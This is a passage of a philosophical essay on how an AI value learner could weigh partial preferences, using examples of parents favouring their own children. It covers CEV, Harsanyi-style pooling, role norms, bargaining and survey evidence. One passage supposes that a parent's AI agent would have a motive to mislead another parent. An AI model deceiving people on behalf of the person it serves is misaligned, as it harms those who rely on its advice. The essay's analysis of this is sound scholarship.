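Both texts also discuss people who care only about themselves. Yudkowsky imagines that 80 per cent of people have "bastard volitions" and vote to let anyone with a computer create and torture sentient beings. He considers this a real possibility but refuses to write protections into the starting rules, because programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. His main safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", who would review the result and could only approve or stop it.

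Arbital offers minorities more protection. It refers to Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which a group can use its limited influence on the issue it cares about most. A note Yudkowsky added in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in the original version, in which a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if bargaining fails. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. To the other 99 per cent, the random choice is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would rather give the 1 per cent all the resources, in return for a promise to do no harm, than take the risk.

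Arbital also describes a fallback in which the project's contributors get an extrapolated vote to accept or reject the result, but not edit it. If they reject it, the AI runs the extrapolation again, leaving out any part of anyone's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. This filter would remove a parent who gave strangers a weight of zero. Ana gives them 0.01, so she would probably pass the filter with her preference for Cleo intact.

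Noor at least gets a say, since CEV extrapolates everyone alive, including very young children. One of Arbital's reasons for including powerless people is that their relatives might take offence if they were left out, but this reason is weaker for an orphan like Noor. Her dead parents don't count unless the living decide that they should.

### Reasons to expect reflection to weaken partiality

The procedure doesn't make Ana impartial, so her own reflection would have to. If she asks why Cleo should come first, she can answer that Cleo is hers, but Femi's mother can say the same about Femi. An outsider who knew both families would have no reason to accept one answer over the other. Ana also knows that if she had had a different child, she would have loved that child just as much. Realising how much her preference depends on chance might weaken it.

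Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that this kind of reasoning is hard to stop once it begins. Human altruism started with relatives and people who could return a favour, as evolution explains. But someone who defends her conduct to a group has to offer reasons the whole group can accept, so she cannot simply say that it benefits her. Once she admits that her own interests count no more than her neighbours', she will struggle to explain why her neighbours' should count more than a foreigner's. Singer extends the argument to animals, but he still allows special duties to one's family if they can be justified impartially.

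Ana can reply that "every parent may put his or her own child first" is also a reason she can offer to the whole group, because it gives Ben and Femi's mother the same permission it gives her. Singer's argument rules out this reason only if the group demands an impartial justification for the permission itself. Even then, Ana might accept that she can't justify favouring Cleo and still want Cleo to have the place.

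History seems to support Singer, since attitudes to slavery, civil rights and women have changed so much. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, doubts that this trend shows where reflection leads. People today naturally approve of the values that shaped them. The trend might have come from a single wave of liberal ideas that could easily have developed differently, from economic conditions that advanced AI would end, or from pressure to conform for the sake of trade and peace. Many groups also won better treatment by campaigning for it, but animals such as chickens can't campaign for themselves.

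Using this history to predict what parents would want has a further problem. People widen the circle when they start to give strangers some weight, as when they come to oppose slavery, but they can do this and still favour their own children. Impartiality would require them to give strangers as much weight as their own children.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith holds that what someone has reason to do in a situation is what she would want herself to do there if she were fully rational, with all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that form a unified whole. He argues that such reasons exist only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in each situation. His evidence that they would is that moral argument tends to produce agreement.

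Smith's kind of convergence allows agent-relative reasons, because the description of a situation can include whose child is in it. If Ana and Ben were fully rational, they could agree that anyone in Ana's position should help Cleo and that anyone in Ben's position should help Dan. They would then agree about every situation and still compete for the school place. So even if Smith is right, fully rational parents might converge on the self-referring form. They would reach the generalised form only if the desires they converged on were also impartial, and convergence alone doesn't guarantee that.

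Partiality might also come to matter less without getting any weaker. According to Forethought, people tend to run out of useful things to buy for themselves sooner than they run out of ways to help others. The same could be true of spending on one's child. Suppose Ana's utility from spending x on Cleo and y on other children is

u = 100 ln(x) + y

Ana spends on Cleo until another unit would add as much to Ana's utility if spent elsewhere, which happens at x = 100. If she has 150 units, Cleo gets two thirds of them, and if she has a million, Cleo gets 0.01 per cent. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but with a million units she behaves almost like a philanthropist.

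Forethought gives this argument some weight but notes that great wealth has not had this effect so far. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of those earnings. Some non-altruistic wishes also grow with the resources available. A parent might want a second thousand years of happiness for her child as much as the first, or want her child to have more than anyone else's.

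### Reasons to expect love to survive reflection

Ana's preferences may not rest on a mistake that more information would correct. She already knows that Femi would gain three times as much as Cleo. Her care weights also rank every outcome consistently, so her preferences contain no contradictions to fix.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes several people whose preferences would change under better conditions. Alfred loves a puppy that is really a simple robot without feelings, and he would stop caring about it in this way if he knew. Denny wants to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but he would give the money to prevent malaria if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Ana has no false belief like Alfred's. Vivid imagination might make her care more about Femi, as it makes Denny care more about strangers, but she would be giving up something meant for her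 daughter rather than a piano.

Giovanni's case shows that consistency can favour partiality. He holds three beliefs that can't all be true: that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two. Singer used a similar comparison to argue that people should give much more to distant strangers, but Giovanni would sooner conclude that the two cases differ morally.

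Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from what she already cares about. Deliberation can correct her beliefs and help her imagine her options, but Ana's would still start partly from her commitment to Cleo. In his essay *Persons, Character and Morality*, Williams imagines a man who can rescue only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. Williams says the man has "one thought too many" if he thinks both that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, and that his wife might have hoped the first thought would be enough.

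Williams thinks commitments like these give people a reason to take an interest in life at all, so Ana can't set them aside whenever an impartial calculation goes against them. This is a good reply to the claim that she must justify loving Cleo before acting on it. It is weaker as a prediction that her commitments would survive reflection, because people sometimes reason their way out of commitments, such as a religion.

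Forethought distinguishes what people would conclude after long reflection from what they would accept now. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they could no longer justify giving the partner's interests special importance, yet still buy the present. Forethought suspects that most people today would see their idealised selves as alien, think reflection unlikely to change their views, or reject the whole idea as confused.

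CEV relies on what the idealised person would want, so this reluctance would not by itself stop the AI from treating Ana as impartial. But Yudkowsky's rules on distance would give her some protection. The harder a conclusion is to explain to the present Ana, the less weight it carries as an instruction to act, though it keeps more of its weight as a warning. If the present Ana couldn't understand her impartial idealised self, that self's wish to give away Cleo's place would therefore carry less weight.

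It is also unclear which idealised version of Ana the AI should consult. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines and admits he can't explain why. Ordinary Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies. He would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but brainwashing would also make someone agree with the views it instilled.

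In a more ordinary example, a novel containing no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists, including altruists who would be dismayed to learn that it would change them this way. A second novel might turn devoted parents into impartial ones. Ana might say before reading it that it would damage her mind, but afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. Whether extrapolated Ana is partial could then depend on whether the designer's procedure includes the book.

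To tell insight from manipulation, Carlsmith considers distrusting any influence that would have worked regardless of its content. But he notes that attachment to one's family is partly like this, since people who grew up in a different family would have become attached to that one instead. The same fact made Ana's love for Cleo look arbitrary earlier. If it discredits her love, it also discredits much of what people value most.

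A designer could choose the procedure for idealising Ana by consulting her present attitudes, her idealised attitudes, or neither. Carlsmith sees problems with all three options, and the second requires the designer to know already how to idealise her. In *Subjectivism and moral authority*, he describes someone who, after exhaustive reflection, still cares about her loved ones and about all beings, "perhaps to different degrees, perhaps impartially".

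### Convergence and trade

A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's essay thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out through reflection what was truly valuable, coming to want it, and mostly achieving it. Forethought considers such widespread convergence unlikely, whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are such facts, people may find the correct view so strange that they won't act on it, or won't want to learn it. If there aren't, people have little reason to converge, because they start with different intuitions and would choose different ways of reflecting.

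Forethought mentions indexical preferences as one obstacle, since each person cares far more about avoiding hunger themselves than about ending it for everyone. But most of its argument would apply even to impartial people. Two utilitarians who agreed that only pleasure matters could still disagree about which experiences are best and what sort of mind can have them most efficiently.

A simple model in the essay's notes shows how small differences could grow. If people's views start at the same point and drift at random, the expected distance between any two grows with the square root of time, so reflecting a hundred times as long leaves them ten times as far apart. Singer and Smith would reject the model's assumption that no argument pulls everyone in the same direction.

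Forethought also sets a much higher standard than CEV needs. It asks whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could have, which it thinks requires getting many details right. Yudkowsky suggests that CEV might apply only "emergency first aid" to civilisation and leave people to decide the rest. Ana and Ben could agree to feed and vaccinate every child while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

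Forethought puts more hope in trade between people who still disagree. Some groups might want a future close to common-sense ideas of a good life, and others might want as much total welfare as possible. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took all the other galaxies within reach, both could get almost everything they wanted. A parent might be especially easy to satisfy. Forethought describes a person who thinks the future is about as good as it can be if "me and my friends and family" live well and nothing terrible happens elsewhere. This person shouldn't expect anyone else to adopt the view, but may not need others to share it in order to get what they want.

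Trade would not help much with wishes that grow with the resources available, such as Ana's wish that Cleo have more than Dan, however much Dan has. Trade also leaves people open to threats. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat them because Bob cares about them. Similarly, someone who wanted Ana's share of the galaxy could threaten to harm Cleo.

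## The case against combining partial values into one objective

Trade lets Ana and Ben keep their separate aims, while pooling replaces those aims with a single objective. Some philosophers and AI researchers object to pooling because they think it loses something even if the designer gets every weight right.

Suppose Ana wants to be the one who reads to her child Cleo at bedtime, and other parents want the same with their own children. The school offers to send each family a trained reader, who would do a child 4 units of good an evening, compared with 3 from a parent. An objective that adds up children's welfare would favor sending a reader to every home, whatever weight it gives each child. The children would be better off, but the parents would no longer be the ones reading to them, which is what they wanted.

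Boltuc (2013), who also discusses reading to children, notes that a theory may leave this job to parents only because that tends to make children happier. Such a theory would give the job to strangers if they did it better. Common-sense morality, however, seems to hold that ignoring a person's position is sometimes wrong in itself.

A designer could add "parents read to their own children" to the objective, with whatever weight parents give it. But the system would then treat reading as a quantity to increase. It would put Ana on the library's evening shift if that let both Ben and Femi's mother go home at bedtime, because two parents would then be reading instead of one. Ana may have no view about how many parents read. A defender of pooling can fairly reply that somebody has to work the evening shift and any shared decision will disappoint someone. The critic objects that the sum includes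 Ana's tie to Cleo only as an amount that other amounts can outweigh.

The habit of treating such ties as amounts goes back to Nagel, who wrote every reason for action as a reason to "promote" something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that doing an act counts as a trivial way of promoting it. Ana, for example, promotes reading to Cleo by reading to her. This wording turns her reason to do something into a reason to bring about an outcome, and a pooled objective ranks outcomes.

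### Ranking outcomes from a place inside them

Amartya Sen accepted that people should judge acts by their outcomes but denied that everyone must rank outcomes in the same way. In *Objectivity and Position* (1992), he discusses the common view that killing someone is worse than failing to prevent someone else from killing. Because a person dies either way, philosophers had used this view against consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Sen replies that the objection assumes people must view outcomes "from nowhere". Othello, for example, has strangled Desdemona, so he can't regard her death as a bystander could.

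On this view, each person's ranking of outcomes depends on their role in them. Regan's definition in *Against Evaluator Relativity* (1983) fits a value learner well. A morality is evaluator-neutral if it gives everyone the same function to maximise, and evaluator-relative if it gives different people different ones. In the earlier notation, the neutral function is R(s) and the relative one is R(s, i). Ana's function ranks "Cleo gets the place" above "Dan gets the place", and Ben's ranks them the other way round.

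Sen doesn't think this makes the rankings subjective. The moon looks small from the Earth, and anyone there can confirm it. Similarly, Ben could confirm that Cleo's success ranks first from Ana's position.

Regan doubts that value depends on a person's point of view the way appearance does. Suppose Jones's son Tommy breaks his leg. Jones calls it terrible, and Smith calls it a shame but not so bad. Two people looking at a mountain from different sides can both be right about how it looks because different patterns of light reach them. Regan finds nothing similar to explain how Jones and Smith could both be right about the leg.

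Even if they could, Regan sees a gap. Jones can truly say that the accident is terrible from the position of Tommy's father and less bad from a stranger's, but neither statement settles which position he should act from. Jones can answer that he simply *is* Tommy's father, but Regan doesn't think this alone explains why he should act from that position. Regan concedes that this argument is weaker than his others, and that he may seem to demand too complete an explanation of why acts are right. A machine that has learned everyone's ranking has the same gap. Its designer can close it by telling the machine whom it works for, but that instruction isn't enough when the machine serves two people.

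### Is "good relative to me" a kind of good?

Evaluator-relative rankings are flexible enough that some philosophers think they can capture any moral view, and rewriting a view this way is called consequentialising. Schroeder's *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’* (2007) illustrates the method with Franz, who should not commit a murder even to prevent Hans and Jens from committing one each. No single ranking gives the right result. If Franz's murders were worse than everyone else's, Hans and Jens ought to commit murder to stop him. But if each man has his own ranking, his own murder can come last in it, and he can then maximise without killing anyone. James Dreier concluded that common-sense moralists aim to maximise the good as much as anyone does.

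Schroeder accepts the construction but objects to the word "good". The method supplies a ranking for each person but leaves unclear what it is a ranking of. Schroeder replaces "good-relative-to" with "orange-relative-to". The theory that everyone should bring about what is most orange-relative-to them has the same structure and gives the same verdicts, yet nobody finds it attractive. If the original theory sounds better, that must be because people already understand "good relative to Ana".

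Schroeder considers two ordinary phrases that might supply the meaning:

- **"Good for Ana"** picks out her own interests. Giving Cleo a kidney is bad for Ana, but it has to come high in her ranking if the ranking is to explain why she should do it.
- **"Good from Ana's point of view"** most naturally means that things seem good to her. If Cleo's success isn't in fact better than Dan's, Ana's point of view is mistaken, and her duty to Cleo would rest on an error.

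Much of consequentialism's appeal also comes from the idea that it can't be wrong to bring about the best outcome. The relative version implies only that Ana may bring about what is best-relative-to-Ana, which Schroeder considers a different claim. *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* argues separately that restrictions like the one on Franz can't fit into a theory that bases all reasons on value.

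Some philosophers reply that Ana's own attitudes determine what is good relative to her. This would suit a value learner, which already represents her attitudes as a ranking. The ranking doesn't need to be described as a ranking of goodness, so Schroeder's objection is little problem for a machine that serves only Ana.

Suppose a designer adds the scores of two parents, Ana and Ben. Ana's ranking scores "Cleo gets the place" at 1 and "Dan gets the place" at 0, and Ben's does the reverse. Harsanyi's theorem still applies, because it uses only how people rank lotteries and not what the rankings are about. But if the two scores don't measure a common quantity, their sum isn't an amount of anything. The weights then only set how much say each parent gets, so the designer can't defend equal weights by saying that a unit of good matters equally wherever it occurs.

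Children's welfare might be a common quantity, but adding it up leaves out Ana's partiality. Including her partiality means adding up the parents' rankings instead, which don't measure any common quantity. Someone who sees pooling as a fair compromise can accept this, but anyone who uses it to find the greatest total good needs another argument. Sen thinks a combined view has to be built from the views people have in their different positions, much as a voting rule builds a result from ballots, and that there may be no suitable combined view to find.

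### A permission is not a weight

Ana might claim only that she is allowed to put Cleo first, not that Cleo's success is better, even relative to her. Samuel Scheffler defended such a permission in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). It lets people give their own projects and attachments more weight than an impartial view would, up to a limit, without requiring them to.

In a simple version, Ana may choose the worse outcome if others lose no more than M times what she would have to give up. Let M be 5, and suppose she has a free hour that would do Cleo 1 unit of good or Femi 3. She may help Cleo, because 3 is less than 5 × 1. She may also help Femi, because the permission never forbids the better outcome. If the hour would do Femi 4 units of good, she may still help either one, but at 6 units she has to help Femi.

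No single care weight gives this result. If Ana's weight on Cleo is 5 times her weight on Femi, she has to help Cleo in the first two cases. If it is 3 times, she has a free choice in the first case but must help Femi in the second. Only a range of weights, from 1 to 5, leaves her free in both. A system that adds up utilities needs one number from that range, and by picking it the designer makes a choice that Ana was permitted to make herself.

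The permission isn't a target either. If the system treated "parents are free to favour their children" as an outcome to promote, it might remove Ana's freedom to secure the same freedom for Ben and for Femi's mother. Ana's permission also gives Ben no reason to help Cleo, whereas a target in a shared objective would give him one.

Regan draws a related contrast between theories that leave people room to act and theories that set an aim for every action. He objects that Sen's approach combines the second kind of theory with conflicting aims. Ana would be *required* to favour Cleo and Ben to favour Dan, so harmony between them couldn't even be an ideal of the theory. If they were only permitted to favour their own children, they could also help each other's.

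A designer can build in a permission by limiting what the system does, so that it leaves Ana's hour alone. It is less clear who could use the permission when a system allocates places for a whole school district. An admissions officer, for example, may put her own daughter first at home but not at work.

### Norms that come with a job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that designers align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, just as people expect an admissions officer to follow the standards of that job. The people affected by the system would negotiate its standards. Preferences would still matter as evidence about what the standards should be and how to meet them.

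Ana's wish for Cleo would then affect her personal assistant and the district's admissions system differently. The assistant could help her write a strong application and remind her of the deadline. It would refuse to invent an address closer to the school, because a good assistant serves its user within limits that protect others. The admissions system would apply the agreed rule, perhaps distance followed by a lottery, and would ignore how much Ana wants the place. Neither system needs to decide how much Cleo counts relative to Dan. The assistant may still learn Ana's tastes, as a user-conditioned reward model does, but it would not derive the norms for helping her from those tastes.

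Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. Raters who compare chatbot replies usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, so their answers are evidence about a standard rather than about what they want for themselves. Even then, a simple majority may be the wrong way to set the standard. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that copies copyrighted stories, but a negotiated norm could give the copyright holders a veto.

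Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also make a practical case against a single pooled objective. An AI that tried to satisfy humanity's combined preferences would face the computing problems of a central planner and would concentrate enormous power. No company likely to build such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. A utilitarian could accept all of these practical arguments. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, a decision procedure is different from a standard of what is right, so following role norms might turn out to be the best way to maximise total utility. They prefer to ground the norms in fair agreement because they doubt that people will ever share a single scale for ranking outcomes.

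People might not agree on norms either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect this to be easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences, and suggest using norms that people *would* agree to when real negotiation is too slow. That seems plausible for a norm like "don't lie about your address", but less so for whether to allocate school places by distance or by lottery, since families who live near the school will prefer distance.

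*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to companies, markets and governments, since an AI that faithfully serves an organisation can do harm if the organisation has bad goals. It proposes that systems use "thick models of value", which represent why people want things as well as how they rank them. A utility function can record that a man puts his health first, but has no natural place to record that he does so to be around for his children. The reason matters in Ana's case because a negotiator that knew she wanted to do the reading herself would offer her an earlier shift instead of a better reader. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes work on such models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

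### Bargaining from a fallback point

Another alternative is to let each party keep its own aim and look for a deal that they all prefer to no deal. The fallback point is what they would get without a deal. John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point.

Suppose a school offers Ana and Ben 12 hours of tutoring for their children if they can agree how to divide it, and nothing otherwise. Ana cares only about her child, Cleo, and Ben only about his, Dan. Each hour of tutoring benefits Cleo by 1 unit or Dan by 3. If Cleo gets h hours, she gains h and Dan gains 3(12 − h). The product of their gains, 3h(12 − h), is largest when each child gets 6 hours, while the sum, 36 − 2h, is largest when Dan gets all 12.

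| Method | Hours for Cleo | Cleo's gain | Dan's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Bargaining, with nothing to fall back on | 6 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Bargaining, if Ana has an offer of 4 hours elsewhere | 8 | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Maximizing the sum produces 12 more units than the first bargain, but Ana has no reason to sign. Bargaining also avoids the problem of the missing common quantity. If a value learner recorded Ana's utilities at ten times their size, the product would still be largest at six hours each, but maximizing the equal-weight sum would switch all 12 hours to Cleo.

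In the last row, Ana has to give up the other offer if she makes a deal. This has no effect on the sum, but bargaining gives Cleo two more hours because of it, even though she needs them no more than before. Bargaining therefore carries whatever advantages people start with into the outcome. Noor, who has no parent to bargain for her, would get nothing even if an hour did her 10 units of good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a deal may count as fair if everyone gains relative to an "originally fair bargaining position". But someone has to decide what position is fair, and bargaining can't settle that. A guardian for Noor would have to be part of that starting position.

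### A separate agent for each person

Ana and Ben could also each have their own AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think little is lost this way when the systems barely affect other people. If Ana's AI plans Cleo's reading and Ben's plans Dan's, nobody needs to compare the two children.

If the agents affect each other, they could fall into Parfit's dilemma for two parents, in which both children do worse because each parent helps their own. In Regan's version, the two fathers can't make an effective agreement to avoid this. AI agents might make agreements more easily, but only if each could trust the other to keep them.

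Advice is a problem too. Suppose Jones could benefit either his own child or Smith's, and asks Smith what to do. Under the theory they share, Jones should help his own child, but Smith should advise him to help Smith's. Likewise, Ben's agent would have a motive to mislead Ana whenever she relied on it. A shared rule of honesty would prevent this if the agents treated it as a limit rather than weighing it against Dan's interests. Regan replies that so many acts influence other people that enough rules to remove every such motive may leave little of the original theory. This would be a problem for a consequentialist, but it needn't be for someone who wants separate agents because rules can constrain them.

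Shared rules don't make the agents equally capable. If Ben can afford a better agent than Dan can, Ben will do better in every contest that the rules leave open.

### Does every alternative end in a sum?

Defenders of pooling have a strong reply in Harsanyi's theorem, which shows that any procedure that ranks lotteries by expected utility and respects unanimity maximises a weighted sum of individual utilities, whether or not its designer intended it to. Even the six-hour split maximises such a sum if Cleo's utility has three times the weight of Dan's, although every other split then gives the same total.

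The reply has more force when there are several possible situations. Suppose a coin toss will decide which tutor comes. An hour with the maths tutor does Cleo 1 unit of good or Dan 3, and an hour with the reading tutor does Cleo 3 or Dan 1. If the parents bargain after the toss, each child gets six hours whichever tutor comes, for an expected gain of ½ × 6 + ½ × 18 = 12. If they agree beforehand to give all 12 hours to whichever child gains more, each child's expected gain is ½ × 36 = 18. This agreement maximises the equally weighted sum of the children's gains. Both parents prefer it, so bargaining case by case loses gains that a fixed set of weights would capture.

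Each alternative avoids the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its premises. Parents who bargain only after the toss give up unanimity about lotteries, since they end up with a plan that both thought worse beforehand. Parents who apply Nash's rule before any toss keep unanimity but give up expected utility for the group. In the first tutoring case, giving all the hours to either child makes the product 0. Tossing a coin to choose the child gives expected gains of 6 and 18, whose product is 108. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss above both of its possible results, which violates expected utility.

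Using role norms means dropping the premise that the system ranks all outcomes. The admissions system only has a rule for filling places, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rationality doesn't require a complete ranking. The drawback is that a rule can block a change everyone wants, such as two families swapping places, until people renegotiate the rule.

With separate agents, there is no group ranking for the theorem to apply to. The agents can still leave everyone worse off, as Regan's fathers do, and each shared rule that prevents such a loss brings their joint behaviour closer to maximising some weighted sum. If the rules prevented every such loss, including losses from lotteries, the results would maximise a weighted sum even though none of the agents was trying to.

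## The factual questions that divide the views

The dispute over pooling is partly about values, but each side also relies on claims about how people choose. Harsanyi thought people could judge what is best for everyone without favouring themselves. Mori's rule works only if someone can separate a person's own interests from her concern for others. Pooling comes close to impartiality only if people's concern for strangers is strong and even enough to outweigh parents' concern for their own children. Experiments bear on all of these claims, though none was designed to test the example of Ana and Cleo.

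### Choosing a rule for everyone

If people drop their partiality when they choose a rule for everyone, a designer could get an impartial goal from Ana by asking her what the rule should be. Harsanyi's moral preferences and Singer's argument about group justification both depend on something like this, and the proposal that people negotiate norms for each AI system depends on it to a lesser extent. If people stay partial, somebody has to impose impartiality on their answers.

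The best-known evidence concerns self-driving cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents about a car that can avoid killing pedestrians only by killing its own passenger. In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Their median answer about how to program such cars was 85 on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties).

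People approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but were less keen to own one. In one survey, 259 people imagined riding alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. Even those who pictured a family member rated the sacrifice, on average, as more moral than not. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. Another 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten others got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

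A person can want others to own such cars without being impartial. Suppose that in a given year Ana has a one-in-a-million risk of being the passenger in such a crash and a ten-in-a-million risk of being one of the ten pedestrians. The table shows her risk of death per million.

| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's car minimises deaths** | 1 | 11 |
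| **Ana's car protects her** | 0 | 10 |

This has the same structure as Parfit's dilemma for two parents. Whatever other people drive, Ana is safer in a car that protects her, yet everyone is safer if all cars minimise deaths. Even an egoist would have a reason to support a law requiring all cars to minimise deaths, since her risk would fall from 10 to 1.

Respondents mostly opposed such a law. In a survey of 376 people, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario. It was highest when an algorithm would save ten lives, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 33 to 46 out of 100. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it put people off a safer technology.

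It is hard to tell whether this opposition comes from partiality. The scenarios put respondents in the passenger seat, so they may have forgotten that they are also pedestrians. They may also object to the state compelling anyone to die for others. Support for enforcement was even lower when a human driver had to make the sacrifice, which suggests that part of the objection is to compulsion.

The partiality that does appear may be mostly for family. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that, in the same data, people who imagined themselves alone in the car slightly preferred to buy the one that minimised casualties. Most car journeys have only one occupant, so the dilemma might arise less often in practice than the headline result suggests, though it would still arise when Ana takes Cleo to a swimming lesson.

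Surveys like these may also be a poor guide to behaviour, and *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from them. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had people drive a virtual car instead. The experiment included a self-sacrifice condition, and drivers generally spared as many people as possible. But drivers in a simulator can be impartial without risking their own lives.

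A UK experiment comes closer to the position of Harsanyi's observer, who chooses without knowing which person she will be. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) gave 300 adults two kinds of gamble. In one, they chose between a guaranteed outcome for themselves and a risky medical alternative that might leave them better or worse off. In the other, they chose as policymakers between equal life satisfaction for everyone and a policy that helped some people and harmed others. The researchers reminded them that the policy would affect them too, and that they didn't yet know how.

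An observer who cared only about her own prospects would treat both gambles alike, but most participants were more cautious about the policy. Excluding gambles that involved death, the median participant treated a step down as 2.2 times as important as a step up when choosing for themselves, and 4 times as important when choosing for society. If the steps are equal in size, this roughly means accepting up to a 31 per cent chance of the worse outcome for oneself, but letting at most 20 per cent of the population suffer it. Cooper and colleagues report that 73 per cent of participants were more averse to inequality than to personal risk, although a column heading in their results suggests that this figure includes people who were equally averse to both.

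The two attitudes were still correlated (0.62), so people who took risks for themselves also tended to take them for society. The difference is evidence against the observer as a description of how people think, but it doesn't show that they favour themselves. They may dislike making one person worse off so that another gains. The personal gambles always came first and had a medical setting, which could also explain some of the difference.

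Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked about the rule more directly. In August 2025 they surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults about the value of raising someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10. They set the value of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100 and asked respondents to value each later step. The median answer fell steadily, to 72 for moving from 5 to 6 and 49 for moving from 9 to 10.

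The answers roughly fit a goal that adds up the square roots of people's life satisfaction, like the one in Sen's objection to Harsanyi. If Noor is at 2 and Cleo at 8, a point for Noor is worth 100 and a point for Cleo 50.

However, the question was hard, and 21 per cent of respondents said it made no sense at all to them. Those respondents gave nearly the same value to every step, so the full sample may understate how much the public favours the worst off. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, then moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in this survey. Layard and Oparina use Cooper and colleagues' gambles to calculate a value between 2 and about 13 for the same move from 8 to 10, depending on how they combine people's answers.

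The survey's main limitation for the dispute about partiality is that it asks about an unspecified "someone". Ana could give egalitarian answers about strangers and still want the next point to go to Cleo. The formula Layard and Oparina fitted also assumes impartiality, since it treats swapping two people's positions as making no difference.

The survey does offer a weak check on whether people set aside their own position. Respondents who rated their own lives at 10 gave much less priority to the worst off than those who rated theirs at 3 or 4, as one would expect if self-interest affected the answers. But respondents with household incomes of £60,000 or more gave the worst off slightly more priority than those with incomes below £20,000, which self-interest wouldn't explain.

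A better test would use parents, real stakes and a rule that binds all of them. Suppose a school district lets parents vote on how it will allocate tutoring. Half of them vote before they learn whose child would gain most, and half vote afterwards. If both halves choose the rule that does the most good, partiality no longer affects their votes. If only the uninformed half does, their agreement depended on not knowing their own positions. The same design would work for AI assistants, with each parent choosing settings for her own assistant and then voting on settings for everyone's.

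### Separating Ana's interest from her concern for Cleo

To count Cleo's welfare only once, we have to know which part of Ana's utility is about Ana herself. Mori's rule requires this knowledge, and so does the simpler proposal to add up self-regarding utilities with equal weights. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't, because it sums whatever preferences people have. If the self-regarding part of someone's utility can't be identified from their choices, a value learner can't compute the corrected goals, even though they are well defined.

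Zame, Tungodden and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Social and Personal Preferences*, work out when a person's attitudes in one kind of choice determine her attitudes in another. A simple link of this kind replaces every outcome for someone else with an equally good outcome for oneself. Suppose Ana's choices for herself show that her utility for money is its square root. Suppose also that she values £50 for Femi as much as £25 for herself, and £200 for Femi as much as £100 for herself. She then values an even chance of £200 for Femi as much as an even chance of £100 for herself, which has a utility of ½ × 10 = 5, the same as £25 for certain. She should therefore be indifferent between giving Femi the gamble and giving him a sure £50.

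In their experiment, participants made risky choices for themselves, riskless choices that affected others, and risky choices that affected others. Most participants chose fairly consistently within each category, with some errors. A large majority also chose consistently with the theory across the three categories, on a test that allowed for those errors. This is encouraging for a value learner, which could predict some of Ana's choices for other people from her choices of a different kind.

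Other results suggest that the learner can't assume Ana will treat other people's risks like her own. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) found in *I Choose For You* that participants were most often more cautious and more impatient for another person than for themselves. This needn't contradict the first experiment. If Ana valued £200 for Femi only as much as £49 for herself, an even chance of £200 for him would have a utility of ½ × 7 = 3.5, and she would prefer to give him the sure £50. For herself, she would be indifferent between the two. She would be more cautious for Femi than for herself, but her choices would still be consistent.

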